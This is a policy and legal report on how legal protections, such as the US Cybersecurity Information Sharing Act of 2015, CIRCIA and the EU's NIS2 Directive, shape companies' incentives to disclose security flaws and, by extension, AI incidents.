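# Legal protection as an incentive to disclose: from cybersecurity vulnerabilities to AI incidents

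## Why a company may stay silent about a flaw, and what the law can change

Companies that make or run computer systems often learn of faults in them before anyone else. Disclosing a fault can prevent harm, because customers can take precautions and other firms can look for the same fault. But it can also expose the company to lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. The United States passed cybersecurity laws in 2015 and 2022 that limit how some disclosures can be used against the companies that make them. Lawmakers and researchers now debate whether companies that train and release AI models should have similar protection.

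A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit or that could cause harm, even if neither has happened yet. An incident occurs when an attacker compromises a system, or when the system misbehaves or causes harm. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Disclosure means telling someone outside the company about a vulnerability or an incident, and the choice of whom to tell matters a good deal.

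### The Google+ bug

In March 2018, Google had to decide whether to disclose a bug that its investigators had found in Google+, its social network. The bug let outside software developers collect profile data that users had marked as private, including email addresses and birth dates. It was three years old, but Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs. The company could therefore estimate that the bug had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of users, but it could not establish how many developers had misused the data, or whether the vulnerability had led to an incident at all.

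*In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Ikuta, 2021) recounts what followed as shareholders alleged it, since no court had yet tried the facts. Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would probably trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and would almost guarantee that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress. Facebook was then in trouble over Cambridge Analytica, a research firm that had harvested Facebook users' data, and Google had so far stayed out of the scandal. Senior executives chose to say nothing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in April and July that its risk factors had not materially changed.

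The Wall Street Journal published the story in October. Alphabet's shares fell on three successive days, senators demanded an investigation, and the first shareholders sued within the week. The appeals court let their claims over the two quarterly reports go ahead, and Google agreed to pay $350 million to settle (Stempel, *Google to pay $350 million to settle shareholders' data privacy lawsuit*). Google denied that the plaintiffs had suffered damages and said it wanted to avoid further litigation (The Record, *Google agrees to $350 million settlement over data leak*). It had settled separately in 2020 with the users whose data the bug had exposed, for $7.5 million (Snopes, *Is This Email About a Google Plus Settlement Real?*), so settling the claims about concealment cost it nearly fifty times as much.

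### Whom the company could tell

Google could have told the government, other companies, the people affected or the public. A government agency can warn other firms and help fix the flaw, though the same government also employs regulators and prosecutors who might act against the company. Other companies can check their own systems for the same flaw, and many industries have organizations for sharing such warnings. The people affected can change their passwords or stop using the product. A public disclosure reaches all of these groups at once, along with investors, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers.

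Information a company gives one agency can also reach others. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. One regulator said lawyers commonly believe that whatever a company tells one agency will reach all the others. A lawyer said that some agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, often ask for anything a company has already given to another part of government. This may deter a company from helping the police catch an attacker.

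### What a disclosure can cost

Lawsuits are the best-documented worry. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (2015) cites a survey of more than 700 IT security practitioners, half of whom named potential liability as the main reason for not joining programs to exchange threat information. Customers may sue over the flaw itself, claiming the company was careless. Someone may also sue over the sharing, for instance if the company passed on private messages while describing an attack. US privacy statutes are somewhat unclear on this. An email provider can probably share the internet address behind a malicious message without being liable, but it may be liable if it shares the text of its customers' messages.

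Companies fear that regulators will use their own reports to investigate and penalize them. The reports can also hurt them in private lawsuits. In American litigation, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery, so a plaintiff could obtain a company's candid account of what went wrong and use it against the company.

Lawyers respond by discouraging investigators from writing such accounts. All twenty-three lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said that they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report after a breach, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because investigators would have to list every mistake in it. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common the practice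 is across the industry, but they did reach most of the law firms that insurers regularly use for this work. Without a written account, a company has less to tell outsiders, and its engineers have less to learn from.

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, sees the same thing happening in AI. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and hoped companies would contribute to it. Eight years on, they mostly do not. McGregor attributes this to legal discovery, because the firms that best understand an AI failure have the most to lose by writing it down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, also expects companies to suppress findings that could prove negligence, because this already happens in cyber insurance. Both claims are informed judgements and are not based on a count of suppressed reports.

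Companies usually rely on legal privilege to keep material out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers, and a related rule, work-product immunity, covers material that the company or its lawyers prepare in expectation of a lawsuit. A company can lose this protection by showing privileged material to an outsider. US courts disagree on whether a company that gives such material to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs, so some lawyers answer regulators' questions only by telephone. Privilege has also become less reliable. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, reports that some courts doubt whether privilege covers post-breach forensic reports at all.

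Information that a company gives the government may be released through a public-records request, including trade secrets that lose their value once competitors can read them. Companies that share information with each other worry about antitrust law, because agreements between competitors can violate it and a successful plaintiff can recover three times the actual damage. In a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, more than a quarter of IT professionals gave antitrust concerns as a central reason for not sharing. The risk is probably smaller than companies fear. The Justice Department and the FTC said jointly in 2014 that technical information about threats is unlikely to help firms coordinate prices, although they added that each case would depend on its facts.

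Other fears look inflated as well. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and suggest that law firms specialising in breaches may stress the risk partly because it brings them business. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations exchange warnings, reports in *Information Sharing* (2026) that an incomplete understanding of legal risk still often hinders sharing. But a company acts on the risk its lawyers describe, so even an exaggerated fear can keep it silent.

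### Protecting the report and protecting the conduct

A safe harbour is a rule that removes or reduces legal consequences for those who meet its conditions. For disclosures, the main question is whether the rule protects the report or the conduct reported. Suppose a company tells an agency about a flaw that exposed its customers' records, and a customer then sues. If the rule protects the report, the customer cannot use the disclosure or its contents against the company. The company can still be held liable for the failure, so the customer can win with other evidence, such as system logs or a former employee's testimony. If the rule protects the conduct, it removes or reduces liability for the failure itself, and the customer may lose even if they can prove the failure happened.

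Legal protection for the report varies in strength. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) was a response to fears of privacy and antitrust suits, public-records requests and loss of privilege, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2016). Schwarcz and colleagues object that the law does not address a larger fear, that people suing over the breach itself can still try to obtain what the company shared. A stronger rule would keep the report's content out of evidence. US courts already apply something similar to repairs. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff cannot use a company's repair of a hazard after an accident to prove that the company was at fault.

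Protection for the conduct is more contentious, partly because it may give companies less reason to be careful. The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy recommended safe harbours to accompany new liability rules for software, according to *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) from NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications. Some respondents to NTIA's request for comments on AI accountability doubted that AI companies should have a safe harbour for harm their systems cause. NTIA treated a safe harbour for sharing safety information among companies as a separate option worth examining.

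Legislators can also offer weaker protections, such as a reduced penalty or a defence in court. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, describes regimes in which a company can receive a smaller penalty or none if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. A company that relies on a defence in court has to raise and prove it, for example by showing that it followed a recognised security standard. Confidentiality is weaker still, because it keeps a report away from the press and competitors, but the agency that receives the report may still be able to act on it.

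### The decision as a comparison of costs

These rules affect a company's choice by changing the expected costs of reporting a flaw and of staying silent. Let L be the company's liability for the flaw, K the extra penalty for concealing it, and D the cost to its reputation. Let q be the chance that the flaw emerges without a report, and r the chance that liability follows a report. A silent company pays L, K and D if the flaw emerges and nothing if it does not, so its expected cost is q(L + K + D). A company that reports avoids K, bears D for certain and faces L with probability r, so its expected cost is rL + D. A company that cares only about cost reports when rL + D is less than q(L + K + D).

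The table sets L at $100 million and D at $10 million throughout. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | q | r | K ($m) | Cost of silence ($m) | Cost of reporting ($m) | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20 | 26 | 90 | Silence |
| Protected report | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 26 | 20 | Report |
| Protected report, flaw less likely to emerge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 13 | 20 | Silence |
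| No protection, heavier penalty, better detection | 0.3 | 0.8 | 300 | 123 | 90 | Report |

Without protection, the company's expected loss is 0.2 × 130 = 26 if it stays silent and 0.8 × 100 + 10 = 90 if it reports, so it stays silent. Protection that cuts r to 0.1 lowers the expected loss from reporting to 20, and the company reports. If only one such flaw in ten ever emerges, though, the expected loss from silence falls to 13, and the company reports only if protection pushes r below 0.03. Once q drops below about 0.08, no protection for the report is enough, because the damage to reputation alone exceeds the expected loss from silence. A confidential report to an agency might still be worthwhile if it harms the company's reputation less than a public one.

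Heavier penalties and better detection raise the cost of silence instead. If the penalty K rises from 20 to 300 and the chance of detection q rises from 0.2 to 0.3, silence costs 0.3 × 410 = 123. That is more than the 90 that reporting costs, so the company reports even without protection. Neither change is enough alone, because silence would cost only 82 with the heavier penalty and 39 with the better detection.

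With q at 0.2 and K at 20, immunity for the conduct leads the company to report only if it has to report to get the immunity. If the law abolished L for every company, whether or not it disclosed, silence would cost 6 and reporting 10, so the company would still say nothing.

A legislature can use protection, penalties or detection to encourage disclosure, and it can combine them, as European aviation law does. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites EU Regulation 376/2014 as proof that a duty to report can coexist with non-punitive treatment, since the regulation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also suggests that systems for reporting harm from AI may work better alongside safe harbours or other incentives.

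Companies' silence seems to depend on the prospect of exposure, as the arithmetic suggests. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) compares attacks that publicly traded companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a prompt disclosure and by 3.56% in the month after an outsider's discovery. The researchers conclude that companies hide the more severe attacks. Part of the larger fall could be investors punishing the concealment, but the companies' own damage estimates and an index of severity support the same conclusion. From the gap in share prices, the researchers estimate that managers disclose once investors see a 40% chance that an attack has occurred. Investors' suspicion is not quite the same as q, and the data omit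 attacks that never came to light.

Amir, Levi and Livne think that litigation is probably the true reason companies stay silent, since suits follow disclosure almost automatically. Yet the companies that disclosed were more often in the technology industry, which the researchers use as a sign of high litigation risk. They explain that this risk also makes withholding more expensive. In the formula, L adds to the cost of silence in proportion to q and to the cost of reporting in proportion to r, so a larger liability pushes a company towards silence when r is greater than q. If legal protection brings r below q, the remaining liability pushes the company towards reporting instead.

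Some AI harms add almost nothing to L. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Securities law requires them to disclose only what would matter to an investor, so these figures do not show how much of the silence comes from fear of being sued. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes, where no single victim can hold the company to account. Protection from lawsuits gives a company no reason to report a harm if it expects no lawsuit, so a government that wants such reports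 would have to raise K or q, or lower D by offering a confidential channel.

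## Protection for voluntary sharing: the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

In 1998 President Bill Clinton issued a directive encouraging the industries that run critical infrastructure, such as banking, electricity and telecommunications, to set up centres where companies could exchange warnings about attacks. Health-ISAC follows this model. But a presidential directive cannot override a statute, so a company that joined a centre still had to worry about privacy suits, antitrust law and public-records requests.

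Congress dealt with some of these worries in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which protects information that a company volunteers to the federal government about the security of critical infrastructure. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), this includes information about attacks, assessments of how well a system would withstand one, and past operational problems. The federal government cannot release a submission under public-records law. State and local agencies that receive it cannot release it either, and may use it only to protect infrastructure or pursue a crime. A company that submits privileged material keeps the privilege. The Act also stops litigants from using a good-faith submission directly in a civil suit without the company's consent.

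That is fairly strong protection for the report, but it applies only to what a company tells the government, so a bank that wanted to warn other banks gained little from it. Congress passed CISA 2015 in December 2015 to cover warnings between companies as well.

### What a company may share, and with whom

CISA 2015 applies to cyber threat indicators and to defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information that is necessary to describe or identify something on a list in the statute. The list includes:

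- probing of a network by someone looking for weaknesses
- a method of getting past a security control
- a trick that leads a legitimate user to let an attacker in, as a phishing email does
- the means by which an attacker controls a compromised machine
- the harm that an incident has caused or could cause, including a description of the stolen data
- a security vulnerability

A defensive measure is a technique or device, such as a filter that blocks an attacker's emails, that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into other people's systems, so the Act does not protect a company that hacks its attacker back.

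Because the list includes vulnerabilities, a company can share a flaw in its own product before anyone has exploited it. The bug in Google+ would probably have qualified. But the statute defines a security vulnerability as an attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A weakness that could cause harm without anyone defeating a control falls outside this definition. This is one reason to doubt that the statute covers many AI incidents.

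The word "necessary" narrows the definition further. A customer's medical history, for example, usually does not help to identify an attack the way an attacker's internet address does. The memo in which Google's staff weighed the consequences of disclosure would not have counted as an indicator, because nobody needs it to understand the bug.

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* permits any "non-federal entity" to share indicators with any other, or with the federal government, for a cybersecurity purpose. The term includes companies, non-profit organisations, individuals, and state and local governments, but not foreign powers. The permission applies regardless of any other provision of law, so it overrides the federal privacy statutes that had made lawyers nervous about sharing the text of customers' messages, as long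 as the text is part of an indicator. The Code's *Construction and preemption* also overrides state laws that restrict the sharing. Contracts stay in force, though, so a security firm that has promised a client secrecy has to check that promise before it warns anyone else.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat. It can review the indicator or use software built to remove such information. If a criminal sends malicious emails from a named account, the company can share the account name because it is directly related to the threat. It would normally have to remove patients' names from a file of stolen data. Anyone who shares or receives an indicator must also protect it from unauthorised access, and a recipient must respect lawful restrictions that the sender places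 on its use.

Sharing with the federal government has an extra condition. To be protected from lawsuits, a company that sends an indicator electronically generally has to use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security. There are exceptions for a regulated company telling its own federal regulator about a threat, and for follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already shared. A company may still email the FBI to report a crime, but it would probably not be protected from lawsuits over that email.

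The Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes the main sharing system in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to its security equipment, which can then exchange indicators with the government's server without anyone writing a message. Government agencies supply most of the indicators shared this way. A company can also submit information manually or through its industry's sharing organisation.

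Homeland Security passes what it receives to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Lawyers who expect one agency to pass a company's information to others are right in this case, so the company has to rely on the limits on what those agencies may do with it.

### What others may not do with it

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) bars lawsuits against private entities for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in accordance with the Act, and requires courts to dismiss any such suit promptly. It also bars suits over monitoring a computer system for security purposes, which matters to firms that monitor their clients' networks. The CRS summary includes "protective actions" among the activities shielded from liability. The Act authorises companies to operate defensive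 measures on their own systems, but the liability section lists only monitoring, sharing and receipt.

A company loses the Act's protection from lawsuits if it breaks the Act's conditions, for example by knowingly leaving irrelevant personal details in the information it shares. An earlier bill text held by the Cyber Policy Portal would also have allowed suits over gross negligence or wilful misconduct in sharing. The enacted section has no such exception, so a company that meets the conditions is protected even if it was careless.

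The antitrust exemption allows private entities to exchange indicators and defensive measures and to help each other with a threat. The Justice Department and the FTC gave a qualified assurance in 2014, which the exemption replaces with a rule. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts, or exchanging prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

The Act protects privilege more narrowly. A company that gives an indicator to the federal government does not waive any privilege or lose trade-secret protection by doing so. This clause does not cover indicators given to other companies, even though encouraging such sharing was a large part of the reason for the Act. A company that shares part of a privileged investigation with a competitor could still waive privilege over that part, and perhaps over more.

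Shared indicators are also exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, and federal agencies must withhold them from the public.

The limits on regulators are harder to interpret. Federal, state and local governments may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions, but agencies may use indicators when they develop or implement cybersecurity regulations. Because the clause protects only "lawful" activities, it does not clearly stop a regulator from acting on an indicator that shows a company skipped a legally required security measure. Another clause partly fills this gap by restricting federal agencies to a list of permitted uses. The list does not include punishing a company for poor security, but it does include a "cybersecurity purpose", and an agency might argue that a penalty serves one.

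The protections differ according to whom the company tells:

| Protection | Federal government | State or local government | Another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuit over the sharing itself | Yes, if the company uses a permitted channel | Yes | Yes |
| Existing privilege survives | Yes | No provision | No provision |
| Exempt from public-records laws | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Government may not use it to regulate lawful activity | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
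| Exempt from antitrust law | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, except for prices, customer lists and similar matters |

CISA 2015 reduces the legal risk of sharing but does not require companies to share. It creates no duty to pass on an indicator, or to warn anyone or act after receiving one, and nobody can hold a company liable for not taking part. Nor does the Act let the government demand indicators in return for its own or make them a condition of a grant or contract. These clauses reassured companies that the programme would stay voluntary, but they also allow a company to receive warnings from others without contributing any.

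### What remains open to customers and regulators

Suppose an attacker breaks into an online pharmacy through a server the pharmacy had not given a security update for five months, and copies 200,000 prescription records. The pharmacy writes up the attacker's methods, the internet addresses involved, the flaw in the server and the type of data stolen. It removes the patients' names and sends the description to Homeland Security's system and a group of other pharmacies.

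A patient who objects to the sharing cannot sue the pharmacy over it. No one can bring an antitrust case over the exchange with the other pharmacies, and Homeland Security will not give the description to a journalist who asks for it.

The same patient can still sue the pharmacy for leaving the server without the update, because the Act bars only suits over monitoring, sharing and receipt, not suits over a failure to secure records. If a court finds the pharmacy negligent, the pharmacy owes the same damages as if it had told nobody. State law may also require the pharmacy to notify the patients, even if it has already shared an indicator.

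The patient's lawyers may also ask in discovery for the description the pharmacy sent out. The CRS paper refers to protection from disclosure "in court proceedings", but unlike the 2002 Act, CISA 2015 has no general rule that keeps an indicator out of a civil trial. The pharmacy can withhold the description if it was already privileged and sending it to the other pharmacies did not waive the privilege. A technical warning that engineers wrote for other engineers was probably never privileged. Schwarcz and colleagues raised this objection, and the text of the statute supports it.

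Regulators can obtain the same facts in other ways. The Act leaves in place every other legal duty to give the government information, and it does not restrict how an agency uses information it lawfully obtains outside the Act. A regulator barred from using the pharmacy's indicator against it can still demand the server's maintenance records and use those.

Some of the most useful information about the breach may not qualify for protection. The definition of a security vulnerability includes processes and procedures, so the pharmacy could share, with protection, that its update routine skipped certain servers. But it would struggle to argue that emails showing a manager had postponed the update to save money were necessary to describe the vulnerability. Other companies might learn more from those emails than from a list of internet addresses, but the pharmacy has the strongest reasons to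 withhold them.

CISA 2015 removes liability that sharing information might itself create. In the earlier comparison of costs, it does not reduce L, the company's liability for the flaw, but it makes a regulator somewhat less likely to use the shared information to impose L. The Act helps a company that wants to report someone else's attack method more than one that would have to reveal its own negligence.

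### The privacy objection

The main objections in 2015 concerned privacy. According to the CRS paper, which draws on the Senate intelligence committee's report on the bill, the debate centred on what personal information companies might share and what the government might do with it. Senator Ron Wyden, who cast the committee's only vote against the bill, called it a surveillance bill by another name.

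The government often needs a warrant or another legal order to obtain people's private messages from the companies that carry them. CISA 2015 lets a company hand over messages voluntarily if they form part of an indicator, and prevents the people concerned from suing. Homeland Security then forwards the indicator to other departments, including Defense, which contains the National Security Agency (NSA). Critics feared that the police and intelligence services would get information more easily than they otherwise could, and would use it for purposes that had little to do with hacking.

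Congress answered these concerns with several restrictions. Companies have to remove irrelevant personal information before they share, and federal agencies have to do the same before they pass indicators on. A civilian department runs the main system, and the president can designate a second agency to receive indicators, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security had to write privacy guidelines that limit how long agencies may keep indicators and include penalties for officials who break the rules. They must review the guidelines at least every two years. The definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and acts that only breach a website's terms of service.

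These restrictions have weak points. The duty to remove personal information covers only what a company knows to be personal at the time of sharing, so a company whose filtering software misses something has not broken the rule. The permitted uses also go well beyond computer security. Agencies may use indicators to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children from serious threats, and to prosecute fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Supporters could reply that few people would want an agency to ignore evidence of a planned killing because it arrived in a cybersecurity report, but that argument is weaker for economic harm.

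People whose data a company has wrongly shared may also never find out. The Act requires federal agencies to set up procedures for notifying Americans whose personal information an agency has shared in violation of the law, but it does not require notice when a company commits the violation. A person cannot discover such a violation through a public-records request either, because indicators are exempt from disclosure.

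The CRS paper reports that recent inspector general reviews have found no personal information shared in violation of the Act, which is some evidence against the more alarming predictions. This finding does not show how much personal information companies share lawfully, either because it is directly related to a threat or because they do not recognise it as personal.

### Lapses, renewals and the dispute in the Senate

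Congress enacted CISA 2015 with a ten-year limit, and its provisions expired on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), a law firm's note, reports that companies lost protection from liability and antitrust claims, the public-records exemption, and the limits on what regulators could do with shared information. A clause in the original Act continued to protect indicators shared before that date. Companies could often keep sharing, but they needed another legal basis.

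Congress restored the Act on 12 November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The Act then expired again for several days during another partial shutdown, until President Trump signed a spending bill on 3 February that extended it to 30 September (DWT, 2026). In September, a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

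The renewals of November and February changed only the Act's expiry date, which raises the question of whether the Act protects sharing that took place during the gaps. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. The wording supports this reading, because the Act is effective for a single period that begins on 18 December 2015, and a later end date seems to bring the gaps inside it. But a company deciding whether to send a warning in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would extend that period, so the protection gave it little incentive to share.

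Most members of Congress who have taken a position seem to want a long renewal. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he would support a long-term renewal if it came with a free-speech amendment. The amendment would make it illegal for the government to pressure social media companies into restricting speech, for example by sending FBI agents to their offices. Paul is angry about the cybersecurity agency's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. In 2025 he cancelled a committee meeting at which members had expected to take up the renewal.

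Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency, which share the initials CISA. A different law created the agency in 2018, and DWT's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) notes that the agency keeps its core powers when the 2015 Act lapses. Letting the Act expire would do little to stop officials from contacting social media companies. But because the Act has wide support and keeps expiring, it gives Paul leverage for an amendment that might not pass on its own, even if the subjects are unrelated.

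Several proposals would renew the Act until 2035. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills. One changes only the expiry date. The other, introduced during the 2025 shutdown, would also have made the protections explicitly retroactive and renamed the programme so that its acronym was no longer CISA. In the House, the homeland security committee unanimously approved a bill by its Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, with some changes to the text. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence, would prefer a medium-term renewal of the existing text to give Congress time to update it for AI. The CRS paper also raises the possibility of making some sharing compulsory, for instance for cloud providers or hospitals.

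The proposal that has advanced furthest is Section 1706 of the House's annual defence policy bill. It would renew the Act through 2035, add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, and require the government to maintain its ability to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Putting the renewal in a defence bill could avoid a vote in Paul's committee. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate on its own version had failed because Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. On 1 November, 35 business associations wrote to the leaders of both chambers' armed services committees, asking them to keep Section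 1706 in the final text.

*Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with another stopgap funding measure. Thune said the defence bill was ready to pass if attached to a larger bill, but the parties were still negotiating over Iran and military spending and had not released a text. CISA 2015 remains in force until 11 December. If Congress does not agree on a long renewal before its term ends on 3 January, the pending bills will expire and supporters will have to introduce new ones.

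## Protection for compulsory reports, good security practice and outside researchers

CISA 2015 makes sharing safer but leaves it voluntary. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require many companies to report serious attacks to the cybersecurity agency and limits how anyone can use those reports against them. The European Union also requires reports but gives companies much less protection. Ohio, Texas and some other states instead reward companies for good security, whether or not they disclose anything. Prosecutors and companies have also begun to protect outsiders who find flaws, and a company has less reason to hide a flaw that someone else may publish.

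### Compulsory reports under CIRCIA

The statute, which appears in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, sets two deadlines. A covered company must report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. Criminals who carry out ransomware attacks typically lock a victim's data and demand money to release it. A covered company that pays such a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack is too minor to count as a covered incident. The company must also preserve the relevant data and send updates until it has resolved the incident.

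A report must describe the vulnerabilities that the attackers exploited and "the security defenses that were in place". If CIRCIA covered the online pharmacy with the neglected server, the company could hardly describe its defences honestly without mentioning the missing security update, and a patient's lawyers would want to see that admission.

Congress gave these reports stronger protection than CISA 2015 gives to indicators. Nobody can sue a company for submitting one. Under the provisions reproduced by govinfo, nobody can obtain the report in discovery or use it in court or before a regulator. The same protection covers any document "created for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting such report". The report is exempt from public-records laws, and the company keeps any privilege it had. The agency must remove the victim's name before sharing information with other companies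 or the public.

The patient can still sue over the missing update. The pharmacy did not create its maintenance records or its manager's emails for the report, so the patient's lawyers can demand both. Under the "sole purpose" wording, an account of the breach that the pharmacy's engineers write to learn from it also remains open to discovery, even if a lawyer later copies it into the report. A cautious lawyer will want one account for the agency and as little as possible in writing for anyone else. Schwarcz and colleagues found that breach lawyers already prefer roughly this approach. CIRCIA may therefore give the government a candid account that the company's own engineers do not get.

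Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not use information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate or penalise a company. A regulator can still act if it learns of the breach from a customer, a journalist or a notice under another law, or if it lets companies file with the cybersecurity agency instead of reporting separately to the regulator. Agencies may also use reports to develop cybersecurity rules and to investigate crimes that arise from the incident.

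CIRCIA treats companies that don't report more leniently than its deadlines suggest. If the agency suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it first asks for information, and the answer gets the same protection as a report, according to the enforcement section in govinfo. If the company doesn't reply adequately within 72 hours, the agency's director can issue a subpoena, and a court can punish a company that defies it. The director may pass information obtained by subpoena to the attorney general or a regulator, who can use it for enforcement or prosecution.

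That section sets no fine for missing the deadline, although the implementing rule must also cover other sanctions, such as barring a company from government contracts. A company could therefore wait to see whether the agency notices, answer the first request, and get the same protection as one that reported on time. In the earlier comparison of costs, CIRCIA lowers r, the chance that liability follows a report, but adds little to K, the penalty for concealment.

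Companies that report incidents voluntarily receive the same protection. The clause that delays the compulsory duties does not mention voluntary reports, so a company that reports today can argue that the protection already applies. But both compulsory and voluntary reports are for incidents and ransom payments. A covered incident must involve an actual loss, disruption or unauthorised access, so a company in Google's position in 2018 would not have had to report a bug without evidence that someone had exploited it.

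### The unfinished rule

More than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA, its duties are still not in force, because they begin only on dates that CISA sets in a final rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, and the statute gave it 18 months from then to issue the final rule. It missed that deadline and a later target of September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026), published on 1 December by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, forecasts publication of the rule around the turn of the year. The duties would probably start at least 60 days later.

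Much of the delay concerns who must report and what they must report. The proposal covers any organisation in 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. The agency estimated that this would include about 316,000 organisations. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes public meetings in June at which many participants asked the agency to drop the size test. Others warned that the definition of an incident would flood the agency with trivial reports, since it includes attacks on systems unrelated to critical infrastructure. The agency asked for better wording but did not commit to any change.

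Some participants also worried about security, because a government database of companies' defences and unfixed vulnerabilities would be valuable to attackers, and rules of evidence would not prevent its theft. The agency seemed willing to consider asking for less detail, but that would make the reports less useful.

Companies also want a single report to satisfy several laws. CIRCIA allows this if another federal agency already requires similar information on a similar timetable and has an agreement to share it. Fein and colleagues note that the proposal identified no existing requirement that would qualify. The bar on using a report in court covers reports submitted to the cybersecurity agency under CIRCIA, so a company that reported only to another regulator would have less paperwork but would probably lose that protection.

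In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) treats this history as a warning. OpenAI's blueprint relies on the term "critical safety incident", and Khan points out that four years had not been enough to settle which cyber incidents companies must report under CIRCIA. AI incidents may well take longer to define, since decades of case law and technical vocabulary already existed for computer attacks.

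### European reporting duties

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022, which member states implement through their own laws, requires organisations such as energy suppliers, hospitals and cloud providers to notify a national authority or incident response team of any incident that significantly affects their services. Article 23(1), reproduced by Springlex (2022), adds: "The mere act of notification shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability."

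Under that sentence, a court cannot hold a hospital more liable because it notified, but a patient or a regulator can still use what the notification contains. The directive's enforcement articles (EUR-Lex, 2022) allow an authority to order a special audit of an "essential" organisation because of a significant incident. If the audit shows that the organisation neglected required precautions, the authority can fine it. Because the fine punishes the neglect, the notification has arguably not increased the organisation's liability, even if the authority would not have ordered the audit without it.

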